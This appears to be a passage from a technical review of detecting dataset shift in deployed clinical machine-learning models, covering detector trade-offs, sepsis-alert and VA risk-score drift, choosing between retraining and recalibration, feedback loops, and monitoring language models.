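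The researchers then tried the method on real changes in the records. It detected differences in age and admission source, a move from community to academic hospitals, and changes in how often one hospital ordered two laboratory tests. It did not detect the switch to a more sensitive troponin test at two hospitals. It also missed the COVID-19 pandemic when the researchers analysed the period as a whole, but with a 14-day window it detected a shift in April 2020, during the first lockdown. The detected shifts all reduced some measure of performance, so the study is better evidence about the method's power to detect harmful shifts than about its false alarms on harmless ones.

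Results at one batch size may also not hold at another. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three detectors on chest X-rays, using synthetic changes and the natural arrival of COVID-19. Detection depended heavily on the number of images and the patients' characteristics.

### Where benign ends

A detector that always raises an alarm has 100% power, so a test report should give the alarm rate on benign shifts alongside the power on harmful ones. In the CALD experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, MMD detected 94% of harmful shifts but also raised an alarm on 83% of benign ones.

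The ranking also depends on the tolerance. Two of the shifts that counted as benign fell just below the paper's 4.8-point tolerance. The table shows how the averages change if the tolerance is 4.0 points instead. GradOrth is a detector that uses the network's gradients.

| Method | Harmful detected, limit 4.8 | Silent on benign, limit 4.8 | Harmful detected, limit 4.0 | Silent on benign, limit 4.0 |
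|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% | 86% | 61% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 64% | 76% | 80% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 45% | 89% | 50% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% | 89% | 13% |

If power and silence count equally, CALD is the best of the four detectors at a limit of 4.8 points, and GradOrth is the best at 4.0. The ranking changes only because two data sets change category, while the detectors behave the same at both limits. A team should therefore recompute published results with its own tolerance where it can. A plot of the alarm rate against the change in risk would be even more informative because it doesn't require a cut-off.

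### How many alarms are true

Even a good monitor gives mostly false alarms if harmful shifts are rare. Suppose 5% of weeks bring a harmful shift, and the monitor has 80% power and a 10% false alarm rate. With b for the share of harmful weeks,

share of alarms that are true = b × power / (b × power + (1 − b) × false alarm rate) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095) ≈ 30%.

A labelled check after each alarm can raise this share. Suppose the model's error rate is 10% in ordinary weeks and 20% in harmful ones. After an alarm, the team labels 100 random cases from that week and confirms the alarm if it finds at least 16 mistakes. The chance of confirmation is 87% in a harmful week and 4% in any other. Over 1,000 weeks, the expected numbers are:

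| | Harmful weeks | Other weeks | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 50 | 950 | |
| Weeks with an alarm | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Weeks with a confirmed alarm | 35 | 4 | 90% |

The two steps together miss 15 harmful weeks, five more than the monitor alone, and require 13,500 labels. Labelling 100 cases every week without a monitor would require 100,000 labels and would find about 44 of the harmful weeks, with 38 false alarms. The two steps therefore need fewer labels and raise fewer false alarms than weekly labelling, but they miss more harmful weeks.

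The 10% in this calculation must be the false alarm rate over all weeks without a harmful shift, including those with a benign one. Calibration on source data usually gives too low a rate. Suppose the monitor fires in 5% of unshifted weeks and 60% of weeks with a benign shift, and benign shifts occur in 20% of weeks. Only 20% of its alarms are then true, whereas using the calibrated rate of 5% would give 46%. The labelled check also becomes less reliable when a benign shift raises the error slightly. If the error rate is 14%, which is within a tolerance of five points, the check confirms about a third of the false alarms.

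A monitor with an average power of 80% can also be permanently unable to detect some kinds of shift. If it has an independent 80% chance of detecting a shift each week, it will almost certainly catch any shift that lasts a month. But if it always detects four kinds of shift and never a fifth, it will miss the fifth however long it lasts. The way to find such shifts is to label random samples in weeks without an alarm.

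### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to alert staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts as a share of patients |
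|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week later | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks later | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks later | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks later | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

A monitor that tracked only the number of alerts would have missed the start of the change. One week after the first case, the number was still falling because the hospitals had fewer patients, but the share of patients with alerts had begun to rise. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The cancellations account for less than half of the rise in the share to 21%. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would give a share of only 14%.

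The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we cannot tell from their study whether its error rate rose. Either way, the extra alerts took up staff time. The researchers also note that many hospital procedures for sepsis assume a bacterial infection, so even a correct alert about a COVID-19 patient might have led to the wrong response.

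### A risk score with constant accuracy and more false positives

For *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) had data on outcomes as well as predictions. They studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict whether a patient will die or need hospital care within 90 days. The score ranks more than five million patients, and those at or above the 90th percentile count as high-risk.

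| Share of all patients, except in the last row | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Had the outcome | 3.76% | 2.97% |
| High-risk and had the outcome | 1.82% | 1.42% |
| High-risk but did not have the outcome | 8.17% | 8.57% |
| Correctly classified | 89.87% | 89.87% |
| Share of high-risk patients who had the outcome | 18.3% | 14.3% |

Accuracy stayed the same because false positives rose by 0.40 percentage points and false negatives fell by the same amount. Monitoring the error rate would not have revealed the change, which the researchers estimate produced 18,288 extra false positives. The health service also uses the score to track whether high-risk patients receive palliative care. Among those who did, the share of false positives rose from 61% in 2018 to 69% in 2020.

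Kolla and colleagues attribute the drift to fewer hospital admissions and deaths and to changes in inputs such as clinic visits and laboratory tests. The first cause alone could explain nearly all of the drift. The score marks the top 10% as high-risk however many fall ill, and it caught about 48% of patients with the outcome in both years. If both percentages stay the same, the drop in outcomes would reduce 18.3% to about 14.4%. This fits the finding that refitting the model without the shifted inputs did not reduce the drift. The researchers point out that recalibration would not help either, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. However, a fixed cut-off on a recalibrated probability would have marked fewer patients as high-risk when the outcome became rarer.

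A new kind of patient doesn't always harm a model's performance. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a tool for blood culture decisions for a year from October 2021. During that time, the hospital treated 328 patients with COVID-19, which was absent from the training data. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.78, within the range of earlier validations, and none of the monitored measures crossed its control limits. An overall average could still hide poor predictions for those 328 patients.

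### Choosing a response

The right response depends on the cause of the shift, but the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) found that most correction methods apply a preset remedy without looking for the cause. The main options are:

| Response | Reason to choose it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Label a random sample | It measures the current risk and can refute a false alarm | Outcomes may take months to arrive |
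| Repair the pipeline | The records have changed but the people have not | The team must first find the fault |
| Recalibrate | The model still ranks cases well but its probabilities are too high or too low | It cannot restore a lost ability to rank |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and labels has changed for good | It requires enough sound, recent labels |
| Restrict use | The harm affects cases that the team can identify | Someone must handle those cases another way |
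| Withdraw the model | Using it does more harm than working without it | Users lose whatever benefit remains |

Labelling and pipeline checks usually come first because they guide the choice among the other responses to an alarm. If mistakes could be severe, it makes sense to restrict the model during these checks.

Recalibration is often enough when the outcome has become more or less common. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the Brier score was 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 without any. The calibration intercept, which should be zero, was 0.034 with weekly retraining and 0.321 without. If the probabilities were otherwise well calibrated, an intercept of 0.321 means that the true odds of admission were about 1.4 times the predicted odds, so a predicted 20% should have been about 26%. Adding a constant to the log-odds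 would fix this without retraining.

Retraining more often does not always improve a model more. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, the average AUROC over six years was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with half-yearly retraining and 0.892 with quarterly retraining. The AUROC of the model that was never retrained was higher than the 0.860 it had during its training period, but its average error in predicting the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.42. A team that monitored only AUROC would have missed this error, which was the problem that mattered to bed managers.

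An alarm can also trigger retraining automatically. Subasri and colleagues report that this worked better than updating at fixed intervals, and that during the pandemic it raised the AUROC by 0.44 compared with not updating the model. That gain seems too large, because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the model without updates would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance. They also appear to have chosen the update settings on the same period they used to evaluate them.

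A retrained model needs its own test before release, since it may have got worse for some users. When Subasri and colleagues fine-tuned their model on more and more data from community hospitals, its performance at academic hospitals consistently fell. Models designed to withstand drift can also do worse. Nguyen and colleagues tried such a version of TabPFN, and it was measurably worse on three of the 14 data sets and made none of the harmful shifts benign.

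*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes an example of restricted use, the sepsis model COMPOSER, which rejects inputs too unlike its training data. This can catch data entry errors and unfamiliar patients, but staff must assess those patients without a score.

Agreeing on limits in advance makes it harder to explain an alarm away. *AEGIS* proposes such a scheme for medical models. In its sepsis example, the system rejects a model whose sensitivity on a fixed test set is below 65%, requires clinical review if it is below 66%, and raises an alarm when a drift score reaches 0.90. The one-point gap between review and rejection is too narrow. Even if all 4,067 patients in the test set had had sepsis, the standard error of the sensitivity would be about 0.7 points, and it is larger because many did not. Testing on a fixed set can detect that an update has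 damaged the model, but not that the patients have changed.

### Retraining on the wrong data

Retraining on faulty records can make a temporary fault permanent. For the music service in the last section, Leest and colleagues simulated a fault that replaced real listening activity with zeros. Suppose 10% of subscribers are inactive and 60% of them leave, while only 10% of active subscribers do. If the fault records zero activity for half of the active subscribers, about 19% of everyone with a zero will leave, and a model retrained on these records will learn that figure. Once an engineer repairs the pipeline, only inactive subscribers have zeros, but the model still predicts that 19% of them will leave instead of 60%.

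A useful model can also spoil its own training data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When the predicted risk is high, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the predicted event does not happen, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a group of patients has a 40% risk without treatment. Doctors respond by treating them early, which reduces the risk to 10%. A monitor based on true labels would fire because the model predicted 40% and the observed rate is 10%, but retraining would be the wrong response. If the team retrains on these outcomes without recording who received treatment, the new model will predict 10%, doctors will no longer treat these patients early, and the risk will return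 to 40%.

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that such updates can remove useful signals and calls for methods that distinguish dataset shift from the effects of the model's own use. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* recommends recording whose care a prediction has affected. A team can then analyse treated and untreated patients separately, although the two groups will differ in other ways.

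The problem can also arise when a model labels its own future training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) simulated this with images. Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images, and the current model labelled either 50% or 80% of the new ones. The model's bias towards the label "dog" grew in both cases, and it grew faster when the model labelled more of the images. Accuracy still rose by 2.4 and 1.6 points because the training set was larger, so a monitor of overall accuracy would have shown only an improvement.

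### Language models in use

A language model's output is free text, so it often has no fixed set of labels and no single right answer. Evidence on how to monitor these models is still scarce. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* lists monitoring them as a direction for future research and includes outdated knowledge and invented statements among the possible causes of declining performance.

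Sequential tests of risk carry over most directly because they require only a loss with a finite upper limit. For example, a reviewer could score each sampled answer 0 if it is acceptable and 1 if it is not. The clearest evidence that this works is the question-answering experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, in which a second language model supplied most of the labels. But those questions had correct answers, whereas reviewers may disagree about a summary or a piece of advice.

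Relying only on a second model to judge answers is risky because a shift can affect the judge too. Suppose 10% of answers are bad, and the judge rejects 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. It then rejects 13.5% of all answers. If users start to ask longer questions and the judge now rejects 15% of good answers, it rejects 22.5% of all answers, although the answers are no worse. Human labels on a random sample of current answers would correct this bias.

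*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes collecting a model's responses under the same condition at different times, grouping them by meaning if necessary, and computing a distance, such as total variation, from either a stored baseline or the previous period. The choice between baseline and previous period matters when changes are slow. If the share of refusals rises by one percentage point a month, each month differs from the last by only 0.01, but after a year the distance from the baseline is 0.12.

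Chance alone can produce larger distances than this. With ten equally common groups and 100 responses in each sample, two samples from an unchanged model differ by about 0.17 on average. A permutation test can set a suitable threshold.

A team can repeat a fixed set of prompts to detect that a provider has replaced the model or that someone has edited its instructions. To detect changes in what users ask, which fixed prompts cannot reveal, the team can run MMD or a domain classifier on numerical representations of current prompts, though a change in topics is not evidence that the answers are worse. Messages within a conversation depend on each other, so the test should sample and shuffle whole conversations, as with the mammograms earlier.

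Label-free estimates of error are harder to apply to language models. The confusion-matrix method requires a fixed list of classes, so it suits a language model that sorts emails into categories but not one that writes replies. Confidence methods require the probability that an answer is right, but a language model assigns probabilities to particular wordings, so a correct answer that can be worded many ways can have a low probability for each wording. Disagreement methods such as Detectron train altered copies of the model, which takes a lot of computation for a large model and is impossible for a customer who receives only its text.
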